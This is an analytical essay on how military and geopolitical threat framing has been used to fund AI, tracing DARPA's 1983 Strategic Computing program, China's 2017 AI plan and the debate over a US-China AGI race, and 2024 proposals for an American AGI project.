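Robert Kahn ran DARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office, which had supported university computer science since 1962. He believed that microelectronics, computer architecture and AI were all ready for rapid progress, and that the lean budgets of the 1970s had left good researchers with too little to do. He wanted to fund what he called the technology base and let the uses follow. He liked to argue that asking for specific results in advance was like asking Lewis and Clark to describe the American West before they set out. In his first written proposal, in September 1982, he requested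 between $648 million and $730 million over six years, citing competition with Japan to justify the sum, and left most military uses to a later program.

Robert Cooper, who became DARPA's director in July 1981, had managed a NASA space centre and was helping to plan Ronald Reagan's defence buildup. He liked Kahn's idea, but when he privately consulted members of Congress and their aides, they told him that so much new money would need a clear, forceful case. Cooper wanted named military products with dates. Kahn's next draft, in May 1983, included a pilot's assistant, a battle-management system and an unmanned submarine. By then, the Soviet Union had replaced Japan as the stated reason for the program.

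The enemy changed between the two drafts, but the research stayed much the same. Kahn still wanted to fund microelectronics, architecture and AI, and he set aside only $130.5 million of the $689 million first phase for applications. We would expect this if the military case was packaging for the research. The military case did make gallium arsenide more prominent, a chip material that Kahn offered as a way to make electronics survive the pulse from a nuclear explosion.

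Cooper was still dissatisfied. While Kahn was in hospital in September 1983, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a chip designer newly arrived from Xerox, rewrite the plan around the applications. Kahn thought the result "inflammatory". He agreed to supply the milestones Cooper wanted, but only if the document named no author.

### What DARPA promised

DARPA's published plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), proposed a product for each armed service. The army would get an autonomous land vehicle that could cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, scout a target and report back. Air force pilots would get an electronic assistant to monitor the aircraft and help with tactics. The navy would get a battle-management system to estimate what enemy forces were doing, propose strikes and draft the operational plan. All three depended on computers that did not exist in 1983. DARPA thought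 the vehicle's vision system would need at least 10 billion instructions per second, while the machines of the time could run 30 to 40 million.

DARPA's military argument was that American forces relied on computers to counter larger armies, and that those computers could not adapt. It gave the example of a radar built to follow any aircraft. In a recent conflict, an opponent that owned the same radar sent planes over the horizon in groups of four, which suddenly split in four directions. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it had lost all four planes, and engineers at home needed several days to write and deliver a fix.

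This was a real problem, but it does not explain why DARPA chose these three products. Kahn had wanted the submarine, but the navy already had secret programs of that kind, so he reluctantly accepted a land vehicle for the army. Clinton Kelly, who took charge of it, had been funding walking robots and at first wanted the vehicle to walk. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes the three applications as a match between what Kahn's research seemed likely to produce and what would intrigue the services. DARPA's selection criteria included a mix of applications that involved all three services.

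In December 1984 a Pentagon advisory panel endorsed the program's applications, but two of its members, both prominent computer scientists, dissented in part. Robert Everett, president of the defence research company Mitre, thought the military needed a better understanding of its problems more than it needed computing power. Frederick Brooks, who had led the development of the software for IBM's System/360, feared that DARPA was favouring glamorous projects over feasible ones. Roland and Shiman conclude that neither Kahn nor Cooper had listened very carefully to what the services wanted.

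### One text for both men

The published plan showed the program as a pyramid and as a time line. The pyramid had networks and tools at the bottom, then microelectronics, architecture and AI, then the three applications, and at the top Kahn's aim, a broad base of machine intelligence technology. Researchers could see support for their fields in it. The time line showed research moving towards military demonstrations, as Cooper wanted, and members of Congress could see products in it.

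The wording also suited both men. DARPA wrote that the applications would "pull" the technology base. Cooper could take this to mean that the AI research would depend on what the vehicle needed, and that the choice of computers and chips to build would depend on what the AI researchers needed. But DARPA also said that it had picked these applications partly for the strength of their pull, so that the new technology would serve a much wider range of uses. Kahn could take that to mean that the vehicle existed for the sake of the research.

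The two interpretations conflicted as soon as anyone had to build something. A manager designing the vehicle in 1984 needed computers that the architecture researchers had not yet invented. He would miss his deadlines if he waited for them, but if he bought existing equipment, the vehicle would not spur the development of new technology.

### Japan, for use in Congress

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers with human-like intelligence. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation* that Japan was about to take over a technology invented in America. Feigenbaum, whose research Kahn's office had long funded, repeated the warning to a House committee. Many of his colleagues thought he was raising a false alarm,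 but Congress believed him.

Cooper and Kahn had been to Japan and judged its researchers to be far behind the Americans and on the wrong path. Cooper still presented Japan as a threat. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he told historians, adding that he had done so "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress and had gone to Japan to gather material for the purpose. The summary and opening chapters of the published plan discuss massed enemy forces and, more briefly, new commercial markets, but do not mention Japan.

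Cooper hardly needed to persuade anyone. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior aide to the House Armed Services Committee, complained to him that DARPA seemed indifferent to "the Japanese threat", and recommended spending substantially more than the $50 million it was requesting for the first year. Congress approved the program in that year's defence appropriation, which Reagan signed on 8 December 1983. This fits Balzacq's version of securitization theory, in which listeners bring their own fears, because the enabling audience was more frightened than Cooper was.

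Congress accepted the claim, but there is little sign that anyone suspended a rule because of it. DARPA released its plan to the public. Cooper insisted on open competition for most contracts, whereas Kahn's office had tended to favour a few established university centres. Cooper came closest to an exception when he diverted $6.13 million of 1983 money to the program before Congress had approved it. Despite the talk of arch-enemies, Strategic Computing was politicized but never securitized by the Copenhagen School's definitions.

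The two threats also called for different programs. If the danger was that Japan would take over the computer industry, the sensible response was better chips, faster machines and more trained researchers, which Kahn wanted to fund. A robot scout would do little to counter Japanese competition and made sense only against the massed armies described in the published plan.

### Where the money went

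DARPA expected the program to cost about $600 million in its first five years. Its published budget, in millions of dollars, gave details for the first three:

| | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military applications | 6 | 15 | 27 |
| Technology base | 26 | 50 | 83 |
| Infrastructure | 16 | 27 | 36 |
| Program support | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 50 | 95 | 150 |

Strategic Computing received $49.1 million in 1984, almost exactly the amount requested, and $62.9 million in 1985, a third less than planned. At the end of 1985 Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings deficit law, which stopped the defence buildup and disrupted the program.

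In the first year, applications received 14.7 percent of the money. Microelectronics received 29.8 percent, mostly for gallium arsenide production lines, infrastructure 23.4, architecture 19.1 and AI 13. Universities got 43 percent of the total, although Kahn's draft of the previous May had forecast 30 at most. These shares suggest a research program with some military products attached. But they exaggerate the emphasis on research, because DARPA planned to increase spending on applications steeply in the late 1980s, once there was technology to apply, and because projects already under way in the lower layers could use money sooner. Gallium arsenide doesn't fit easily into either reading. It was the most military item in the research budget, and in 1984 it moved to the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile-defence program.

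### The vehicle and its audience

The program's promises influenced the schedule for the land vehicle. In August 1984 DARPA gave the aerospace company Martin Marietta a contract worth $10.6 million over three and a half years. Kelly had asked vision researchers what milestones would be reasonable, found their answers too cautious and, as he recalled, "sort of added twenty percent". When they objected, he compromised on a schedule that they still thought was too hard. DARPA then added a demonstration in May 1985, six months earlier than planned, perhaps to coincide with congressional budget hearings.

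Martin Marietta could not risk using experimental parts, so it bought most of its equipment off the shelf. At the demonstration, the vehicle followed a kilometre of road near Denver in just under 18 minutes, about walking pace. DARPA said this was a hundred times faster than any previous autonomous vehicle. Some of the researchers whose work was supposed to guide the vehicle did not yet have contracts. MIT got its contract in August, three months later.

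Detecting the road was much harder than anyone had expected. Shadows, dirt on the tarmac and, in autumn, low sunlight glinting off pebbles all caused errors. One program for finding the road worked only on flat ground, another handled hills but failed on curves, and a program that could manage both ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers. Because another public demonstration was always a few months away, the engineers worked on whatever the next milestone required. The vehicle was also meant to be a test bed for university researchers, but rehearsals left too little time for that. Martin Marietta ran more than 400 tests in two months before the June 1986 demonstration.

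University researchers had done open-ended work under DARPA's earlier vision program, but the new contracts required working software within two years. At Carnegie Mellon, Chuck Thorpe worried that DARPA was letting the scientific goals be "subverted in favor of engineering and demos". Martin Marietta's need for speed, for instance, pushed aside questions that were better studied slowly. Carnegie Mellon asked to build its own vehicles from commercial vans, the first two for less than $1.2 million, so that its researchers could try risky ideas away from the press. Ronald Ohlander, the DARPA manager for AI, had worried from the start that Martin Marietta would have no time for experiments, and he backed the proposal.

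The military framing constrained work on the Autonomous Land Vehicle, because the program's milestones determined what engineers built and what they left alone. But DARPA had written those milestones itself, and the pressure to meet them came from the need to keep Congress and the armed services interested. The engineers were working to fulfill a promise of military superiority without much contact with the soldiers who were supposed to benefit.

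The navy and air force applications had closer ties to their users. The navy set the requirements for the battle-management programs at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor, where its officers tested the programs on the same data the real command centre received. Experienced flight crews and air force engineers advised on the pilot's assistant, and air force scientists did most of the planning for it. Kelly's vehicle got the publicity, but these two projects were closer to what Cooper had told Congress he was buying.

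### What lasted

Conway, Cooper and Kahn all left DARPA in 1985. By 1987 their successors had scaled back the plans for computer vision. They no longer expected a vehicle to carry out reconnaissance in changing surroundings by 1993, and they had given up on running vision software on a machine with a million processors. Jack Schwartz, who took over the computing office that November, thought that DARPA should "surf" on the most promising technologies and that AI was not the next wave, according to the encyclopedia article *Strategic Computing Initiative*.

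Results were uneven. Speech recognition programs reached the original target of 10,000 words of continuous speech from any speaker, and programs for understanding written English did better than planned. Computer vision fell well short, as did the attempt to build a general-purpose expert system, a shell that could take on the rules of any specialist's job. Roland and Shiman report that the program never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised. Its managers dropped the weak parts, kept the strong ones and called the new arrangement "high performance computing". Scientific "grand challenges" replaced machine intelligence as the goal, but the strategy and even the tactics stayed the same.

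Faster computers were on Kahn's list in 1982, before anyone had mentioned a robot scout, and they were still on DARPA's list after the Cold War ended. If what an agency keeps is a guide to what it wanted, this suggests that DARPA wanted what Kahn wanted. But *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, suggests that many of the goals were premature. DARPA may have sincerely wanted machines that could see and reason, and dropped them because nobody could make them work. Both explanations fit the record from the 1990s. The drafts of 1982 and 1983 are better evidence, because Kahn wrote down his priorities before Cooper added the military products.

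### Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

Some computer scientists took the program's military aims at face value and opposed them. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility grew out of an electronic discussion group about nuclear war that staff at Xerox's Palo Alto research centre started in 1981. It incorporated in March 1983, two weeks before Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative. In Roland and Shiman's account, the group argued that the applications drove the program, so anyone who worked on its chips, software or even theories of cognition was ultimately helping to build killing machines.

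The group also objected to autonomy. It doubted that any computer in the foreseeable future could tell an enemy from a friendly soldier or a child, and it expected the scouting vehicle to become a robot tank. Terry Winograd, an AI pioneer who later chaired the group, and his colleague Severo Ornstein argued that computers were too unreliable to control nuclear weapons. Members were comfortable with Kahn but alarmed by Cooper, particularly after he lost his temper with two senators who asked whether a president would have time to approve firing missile defences.

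Many people suspected Strategic Computing was a cover for missile defence. Roland and Shiman call the evidence for a link circumstantial but impressive. Cooper claimed to have named both programs, and he connected them more than once in testimony, although he privately thought missile defence would not work.

The opposing view was that the military aims were a way to raise money. Much of the computing profession seems to have doubted DARPA's claims but welcomed its funds, assuming that any exaggeration was the agency's problem. At a conference in 1985, one participant said the program was already a success because "we've got the money". The protests also helped DARPA, because Pentagon officials had a higher opinion of a program that could provoke talk of killer robots.

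For most of the program, the record supports the people who called the military aims a funding device. Kahn had chosen the research on chips, parallel computers and AI before the military products existed, and this research received about 62 percent of the first year's money, while the applications received less than 15 percent. The critics were right about the applications, which shaped what their engineers built, and the navy and air force projects had a real military purpose. The critics' robot tank also had a basis in DARPA's published plan, which anticipated autonomous vehicles on "reconnaissance and attack missions" and said that defence against nuclear missiles would probably have to rely almost completely on automated systems.

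Showing that the aims were packaging does not fully answer the group, however, because its members were asking what the armed forces would do with the research as well as why DARPA was paying for it. Speech recognition was on Kahn's list from the beginning and would have interested researchers even without a military use, but by the end of the program engineers were building it into military systems.

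## China's 2017 AI plan and the dispute over whether China is racing

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published the New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's leading AI power by 2030. American officials who ask for money to race China have to argue that China is racing, much as DARPA's director had to argue about Japan in 1983. The Chinese threat is harder to dismiss than the Japanese one, because China's leaders announced that they meant to lead. People disagree about whether those leaders are trying to build AGI and whether their announcement was meant for foreigners at all.

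The plan had three steps, each with a target for the size of the AI industry. China would catch up with the leading countries by 2020, with an industry worth more than 150 billion yuan. By 2025 it would make major breakthroughs in some parts of the technology, and the industry would be worth more than 400 billion yuan. By 2030 it would lead the world, with an industry worth more than a trillion yuan. None of the three steps mentioned AGI. The State Council also called AI a new focus of international competition and wanted civilian and military users to share research.

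### Provinces that had already started

Many foreign analysts concluded that Beijing was directing a single national effort. According to a 2019 report for the US Congress, quoted in Jinghan Zeng's *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2020), most analysts thought China's "unified, whole-of-government effort" gave it a distinct advantage. Zeng, who studies Chinese politics at Lancaster University, thinks the opposite is true.

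Citing a Chinese industry report, he counts 20 AI plans that 14 provinces published in 2015 and 2016. Eleven date from 2015, before central ministries issued their three-year AI plan in May 2016. All 14 provinces published more plans after July 2017. Many of these continued or lightly revised the old ones, although to outside observers they looked like obedience to Beijing. A province could get central support for what it was already doing by presenting its new plans as a response to the State Council.

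Zeng attributes this to how China has run its economy since the late 1970s. Market reforms made local governments responsible for local growth and gave them enough independence to reinterpret or even ignore Beijing's orders. They compete with each other for investment, workers and central support. Beijing therefore governs partly through slogans, which it keeps vague so that each province can fit its own projects under them. It also adopts local experiments that have worked. China's national policy for attracting talent, for example, grew out of efforts by cities such as Wuxi to bring back entrepreneurs from overseas.

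In Strategic Computing, the officials asking for money chose how to frame the work, whereas in China, on this account, the audience did. Provincial officials used Beijing's language to describe projects they had already planned.

The count of 20 plans depends on a broad definition of an AI plan. Zeng's own example is Guangdong's 2016 plan for "intelligent manufacturing", which many people at the time would have called automation. Even where provinces began a policy, Beijing may have since taken it over. Wu (2025), in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, gives Zeng some later support. Wu finds that local governments still play a pivotal role in carrying out AI policy and experimenting with it, although authority in China remains more centralized than in the United States.

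### Why a one-party state has to persuade

Zeng's *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), published a year after his article on the provinces, applies the Copenhagen School's theory to what Chinese officials say about AI. He identifies the central government as the securitizing actor and argues that it uses the language of security to mobilize its audiences: local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public.

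Zeng thinks that this language is readily accepted because of old anxieties about Chinese technology and the Communist Party's concern for its own survival. Tension with other great powers has added to both. *Shooting the Suns*, an essay in The Ideas Letter on Chinese attitudes to AI, gives some of the history behind the anxiety. Science and technology helped rescue the country from foreign aggression and internal collapse, so falling behind recalls those dangers as well as threatening sales.

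The Chinese government needs effort from Zeng's audiences, even though it does not formally need their acceptance. Its legislature does not refuse budgets, and no opposition party can campaign against an AI program. But a provincial governor can announce an AI plan and then spend his time on other things, and a company can relabel its existing software, without either disobeying. The warning that China will fall behind gives both of them a reason to do the work, or at least an acceptable reason to ask for money.

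The public matters because, as Juha Vuori argued, an authoritarian government also needs legitimacy. In *Artificial Intelligence and China's Authoritarian Governance*, Zeng (2020) describes AI as part of a set of digital tools that the Party uses to try to improve public services and strengthen its control. If the tools work, citizens have another reason to accept the government.

Securitization theory still applies to China, with some adjustments. The enabling audience there is whoever has to carry out the policy, rather than whoever can authorize the money, as in Washington. An analyst should therefore ask whether provinces and companies did anything they would not have done otherwise. Zeng's two main claims are in tension on this point. In his study of the provinces, he describes their enthusiastic responses as a political performance by people who cared about money and had little awareness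 of geopolitics. If so, the security language may have drawn public enthusiasm without persuading many of them. Zeng can fairly reply that he was describing a trend in 2021, not a finished securitization, but that still leaves acceptance unproven.

Zeng denies that China has a unified AI strategy and also describes a central government that securitizes AI. These claims seem compatible, though some readers see a deeper contradiction. Beijing has to talk to its provinces about threats because it cannot simply command them, and a government that could would have no use for a securitizing move.

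The requirement of an exception is harder to apply to China, because its government can routinely hide a budget or give orders to a company. Almost everything it does is exceptional by American standards but within its own normal powers. An analyst can still compare present policy with past Chinese practice and ask whether Beijing took back some freedom that provinces or firms had enjoyed since the reforms. By that standard the 2017 plan was not much of an exception, because China usually promotes an industry with targets and slogans.

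### Security against rivals and security for the Party

Xi Jinping, the Party's leader, has called AI "an important strategic handhold" in global technological competition and wants its core technologies "firmly in our own hands". But the plan's numerical targets were all for industry size, and at the Party congress in October 2017, Xi presented AI as a way to make China a major manufacturing power. Zeng considers economic growth the most important goal of China's AI plans and credits private entrepreneurs with most of the industry's progress.

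The state was also building AI for use at home. Horton and Zeng (2021), in *Can China become the AI superpower?*, date an ambitious national strategy for AI-driven governance tools to 2017. Beijing also sought self-reliance in semiconductors. It wanted China to meet 70 percent of its own needs by 2025, but estimates for 2024 put the figure at about 30 percent.

By the allocation test, language about international competition accompanied economic development and domestic administration more than any visible drive for military superiority. The comparison covers only the civilian side. Outsiders know much less about what the People's Liberation Army spends on AI, and because the plan calls for sharing research, civilian work could help the military.

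OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, finds that its success made Chinese officials anxious about losing ground to the United States and also about threats to ideology and to the regime. They responded with measures to regulate generative AI and preserve stability at home. Fear of losing ground is a reason to build faster, but fear of what a chatbot might tell people is a reason to slow companies down until someone has checked their models. An American who hears Chinese officials call AI a matter of national security may therefore think they are talking about competition with the United States when they are talking about censorship.

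Liu and Tan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Authority*, divide Chinese technology policy since 1949 into three eras and call the one that began in 2012 "comprehensive securitization". Their starting date is five years before the AI plan and long before American politicians began to talk about a race to AGI. If Liu and Tan are right, American talk of a race may have strengthened the trend but cannot have started it. China's industrial goals have stayed fairly practical. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 set targets for how widely people and firms should be using AI by 2027 and 2030, but again gave no date for AGI.

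### Who is trying to build AGI

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies the risks of AI, disputes the claim that China is racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He made his case in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a chapter that circulated in 2025 and appeared in a book the following year. He does not dismiss superintelligence itself. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him on the assumptions behind the strongest version of the race: AI would have to speed up AI research, and at some point the leader would have to be able to keep its lead indefinitely. He finds it plausible that such a point exists, but concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

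If that is right, the race to AGI is for now mainly between American companies. Several of them have said they are in it. Amadori and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that it is now aiming beyond AGI, at superintelligence, and they list Meta's new superintelligence laboratory and Safe Superintelligence, a company founded solely to build superintelligence. Such companies can point to a foreign rival when they lobby against regulation or for public support. In August 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

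Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (October 2026) take up Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find that China is not obviously talking or behaving as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. They add the qualifier "at any rate in public", which is necessary because a secret program would look the same from outside. Such a program would be hard to hide, though, since training the largest models takes huge data centres and scarce chips.

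They also point out that the American government has not raced consistently. It has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, and it now lets Nvidia sell its H200 to China under certain conditions. A government that believed its warnings about a decisive contest would be unlikely to sell its rival the chips to compete. In September 2026 the two countries also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, though each gave it a different name.

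The best evidence against Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument comes from Chinese companies. Amadori and colleagues count the internet company Alibaba among the established firms pursuing superintelligence, and cite a Bloomberg report that its chief executive, Eddie Wu, had made AGI its primary objective. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has also said that his company's goal is AGI. DeepSeek's work gives that goal some weight, since Carnegie Endowment researchers (2025) describe the release of its R1 model in early 2025 as having transformed the global AI landscape overnight. But chief executives, too, describe their plans in ways meant to appeal to an audience, and talk of AGI attracts investors and engineers in Hangzhou just as it does in San Francisco.

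The evidence for officials is thinner. They clearly want China to lead in AI. *A Reshaped World?*, written by scholars at Huaqiao University after the release of ChatGPT, argues that leadership in AI research and its applications will be pivotal to the distribution of power between states. By October 2025, NBC News was reporting that China had started to talk about superintelligence, and Rendall and colleagues themselves cite that article as a counterpoint. None of this amounts to a state program to build AGI before the Americans do.

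An American planner could argue that ownership hardly matters, because Beijing could immediately take over Alibaba or DeepSeek if either built AGI for profit. Zeng's evidence of weak central control only partly answers this, because it concerns dozens of provincial governments, and taking over one company is much easier than steering all of them. So the planner has good reason to watch Chinese laboratories closely. But he is describing a race that could start, while much American rhetoric describes one already under way. Even Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 portrayed China as a formidable competitor, wrote of what would happen "if and when" the Party mobilizes.

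### How talk of a race could start one

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, separated the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of talking as if there were one. They worried that developers would cut corners on safety and governance and that conflict would become more likely. They also saw some basis for the talk, since research groups in industry were competing for a small pool of talent and states such as China had announced ambitious goals.

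Their concern has since grown into an argument that talk of a race could start one. Suppose an American official tells Congress that China is racing to AGI in order to get his budget approved. Officials in Beijing read the testimony and cannot tell whether he is only seeking funding or describing what the United States intends to do. If they also believe that the first country to reach superintelligence could disarm all the others, waiting to find out is dangerous. They start their own program, which the American official then cites as evidence for his original claim.

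Beijing wrote a slogan for its provinces, and analysts in Washington read it as a geopolitical master plan. Zeng notes that some of them wanted the American government to adopt a similar approach. He thought their anxiety unnecessary because Beijing lacked the capacity to carry out the strategy they feared.

Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers that would follow if American talk goaded Beijing into competing:

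- The United States could lose the race, since at most one country can win it.
- The race could lead to war. Each side would find it hard to measure the other's AI, so both might go into a crisis expecting to win, and a country that saw its rival about to gain a decisive advantage might attack first. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which is already a likely place for such a crisis.
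- People could lose control of the AI itself, because countries in a hurry would spend less time on making it safe. Secrecy would also make the danger harder to discuss in public.

They do not expect a ban to solve this, because better algorithms would eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They put more hope in joint safety research and in giving the results away. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because it did not want Soviet weapons to go off by accident either.

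The argument that talk of an AI race is self-fulfilling depends on Chinese officials believing that talk, and they have reasons not to. They have written slogans for their own provinces, so they may recognize it as a bid for funding. They may also consider superintelligence science fiction, a reaction that Rendall and colleagues, citing Ó hÉigeartaigh, expect from policymakers generally. If so, talk of a race to build it will not frighten them much.

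The claim that China is not racing is also in some tension with the warning that American talk of a race will start one. The congressional commission called for a new Manhattan Project in November 2024, and American politicians and executives have talked about the race a great deal since. If China is still not racing two years later, the talk has not yet had the effect its critics predict. They can correctly reply that large programs take time to organize, but nobody has yet observed the self-fulfilling race they warn about.

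Showing that American rhetoric changed Beijing's course would require a record of Chinese priorities before that rhetoric and a clear departure from them afterwards. More spending on AI would not be enough, because a government that wants a larger industry will spend more anyway. The change would have to make little sense unless the aim is to reach AGI first. For instance, Beijing might take chips away from companies that use them for ordinary products and give them to a single national project, stop DeepSeek from publishing its models, or replace its targets for the industry with a date for AGI.

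Even then, American rhetoric might not be the cause. Zeng describes a security dilemma in which each country treats the other's technological advances as a threat, so a product such as ChatGPT could prompt a Chinese reaction without any American speech. Export controls also hurt China whatever reasons American officials give for them. If China changed course soon after a new American model or a tighter rule on chips, the timing would suggest it was reacting to those actions. Rhetoric would be a more likely cause if the change followed a prominent statement at a time when neither the technology nor the controls had changed much, and more likely still if Chinese officials cited the statement in their own directives.

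Chinese officials may never be as candid as Cooper was about Japan, and party archives are mostly closed. Provincial plans may give an earlier sign, because provinces publish them and tend to rewrite them to suit whatever Beijing is funding.

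## The 2024 calls for an American AGI project

In 2024 two American documents called for a government project to build AGI before China did. In June Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI had dismissed that spring, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays. In November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, put an AGI program at the top of its annual recommendations. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to set up and secure such a program, reports that people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years before Aschenbrenner's essays brought it into the mainstream.

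### A forecast that is also a request

In the chapter *The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and electricity, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He imagines that the companies might stay private and work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

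In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would do the work of billions of scientists and compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. In the Gulf War of 1991, a technological lead of 20 to 30 years allowed the American-led coalition to destroy more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks while losing 31. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive. The leading country might disarm a nuclear power by tracking its submarines and sabotaging its forces with swarms of tiny drones. He takes China seriously as a competitor because it builds power stations much faster than the United States and could steal American algorithms.

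The essays follow the plot the Copenhagen School described. According to them, the survival of the free world is at stake, American laboratories will leak the decisive breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, and the Project is the way out. *Questionable Narratives of Situational Awareness*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, objects that such nationalistic storytelling makes the essays easier to dismiss.

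Aschenbrenner says his main claim is descriptive, and that the project is coming whether anyone likes it or not. But he also calls it the only sane option, and The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* observes that he both expects the project and calls for it. He moves from prediction to recommendation in a single step, writing that if the project is inevitable, "earlier seems better".

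A forecast is an unusual form for a securitizing move because it contains no request for permission or money that Congress could refuse. Congress can only disbelieve it. Officials who do believe this forecast have a reason to start work at once, and doing so would help make it true.

The predicted date of AGI matters more to Aschenbrenner's case than it would to an ordinary policy paper, because a danger twenty years away does not call for emergency measures. His readers therefore need to judge how likely AGI by 2027 is. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, thought that the argument for that date depended on assumptions that needed more scrutiny, and pointed out that Aschenbrenner had started an investment fund. The fund invests in AI, so he stands to gain if people believe him. That is a good reason to check his forecasts, though it doesn't make them wrong.

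### The commission's recommendation

The commission released 32 recommendations on 19 November 2024, the first of them on AGI, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. The Washington Times (2024) quotes the commission as asking Congress to fund a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. The commission also wanted Congress to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud computing and data-centre companies. It wanted the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the American system for ranking defence orders, which requires suppliers to fill those orders before any others.

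These measures would easily count as exceptions. Long contracts give Congress fewer chances to reconsider, and a DX rating forces private firms to fill government orders before those of customers who may have ordered first. The commission's stated reason was much milder than its remedy. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. Losing influence is serious, but states usually survive it. By invoking the Manhattan Project, the commission suggested a mortal danger that was missing from its stated reason.

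The evidence of a race was also general. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the report as calling the US and China "neck and neck", with the lead varying by technology. This judgement covers critical technologies as a group and does not establish whether Beijing was trying to build AGI.

The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, which would also "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that is only as good as people meets the first part of this definition but not the second. The program's managers would have to decide whether the work was finished when its system matched an ordinary professional or when it surpassed every expert, and the second goal could take years longer and cost much more.

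The parts of the two securitizing moves are as follows:

| | Aschenbrenner | The commission |
|---|---|---|
| Securitizing actor | A former OpenAI researcher | An official advisory body |
| Referent object | The free world, led by the United States | American power and technological leadership |
| Threat | China building or stealing superintelligence | China reaching AGI first |
| Audience | AI researchers and security officials | Congress |
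| Measures | Merged laboratories, secret sites, state command | A funded program, multiyear contracts, DX ratings |

Aschenbrenner's intended audience is the hardest element to identify. In *Parting Thoughts* he writes that perhaps a few hundred people understand what is coming, and that he knows, or is one acquaintance away from, everyone who could plausibly run the Project. He was addressing people who might have to build it, but he had no official standing, unlike the commission, which spoke directly to Congress, the body that could authorize the money.

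### "Against Aschenbrenner"

Six weeks after the essays appeared, *Against Aschenbrenner* (Deogin, 2024) used securitization theory to attack them. Deogin is evidently Gideon Futerman, a researcher on catastrophic risks, because the piece also appears on LessWrong under the account name GideonF.

Futerman counted 31 uses of "national security" in *Situational Awareness* and 6 of "humanity". He also found 7 uses of "existential", of which only one clearly referred to the danger AGI poses to humanity, while three described a race with China. He concluded that Aschenbrenner had presented China as the threat and the United States as the thing to protect, with humanity as an afterthought.

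These are small numbers for a book-length work, and they depend on which words are counted. Aschenbrenner often writes "mankind" or "self-destruction" where another writer might use "humanity". He devotes a chapter to controlling superintelligent systems, and the last of the three tenets of what he calls "AGI realism" is that "we need to not screw it up". The other two tenets, that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that America must lead, support Futerman's reading better than the counts do. So does his one-sentence dismissal of a pause in AI development.

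Futerman takes from Sears the view that national security narratives tend to defeat efforts to protect humanity as a whole. He adds that Aschenbrenner's forecast is performative, meaning it helps create the dangerous world it claims to describe. If officials come to see AGI supremacy as necessary for survival, they will race even if nobody is racing against them. Secrecy would then move decisions into the security establishment, where scientists worried about safety have little influence. Futerman cites the atomic scientists, who helped start the atomic bomb program and later lost the argument over international control.

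He also finds a problem with Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to get well ahead and then use some of its lead to work on safety, perhaps by delaying for six months at a critical point. The government would have to stop treating AGI as an emergency after years of telling everyone involved that it was one. The Manhattan Project did not slow down when the Alsos mission found that Germany had no bomb. Officials in an AGI project could also misjudge their lead, as Americans misjudged the "missile gap" with the Soviet Union.

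Aschenbrenner also argues that superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrence. If China's leaders believe this too, they have a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeds. If they do not, China is less likely to race and there is less need to hurry. Aschenbrenner partly concedes the risk of war, writing that the incentives for a first strike will be "tremendous". He could reply that China might not notice until late and then move fast, but this leaves little time for the healthy lead he is counting on.

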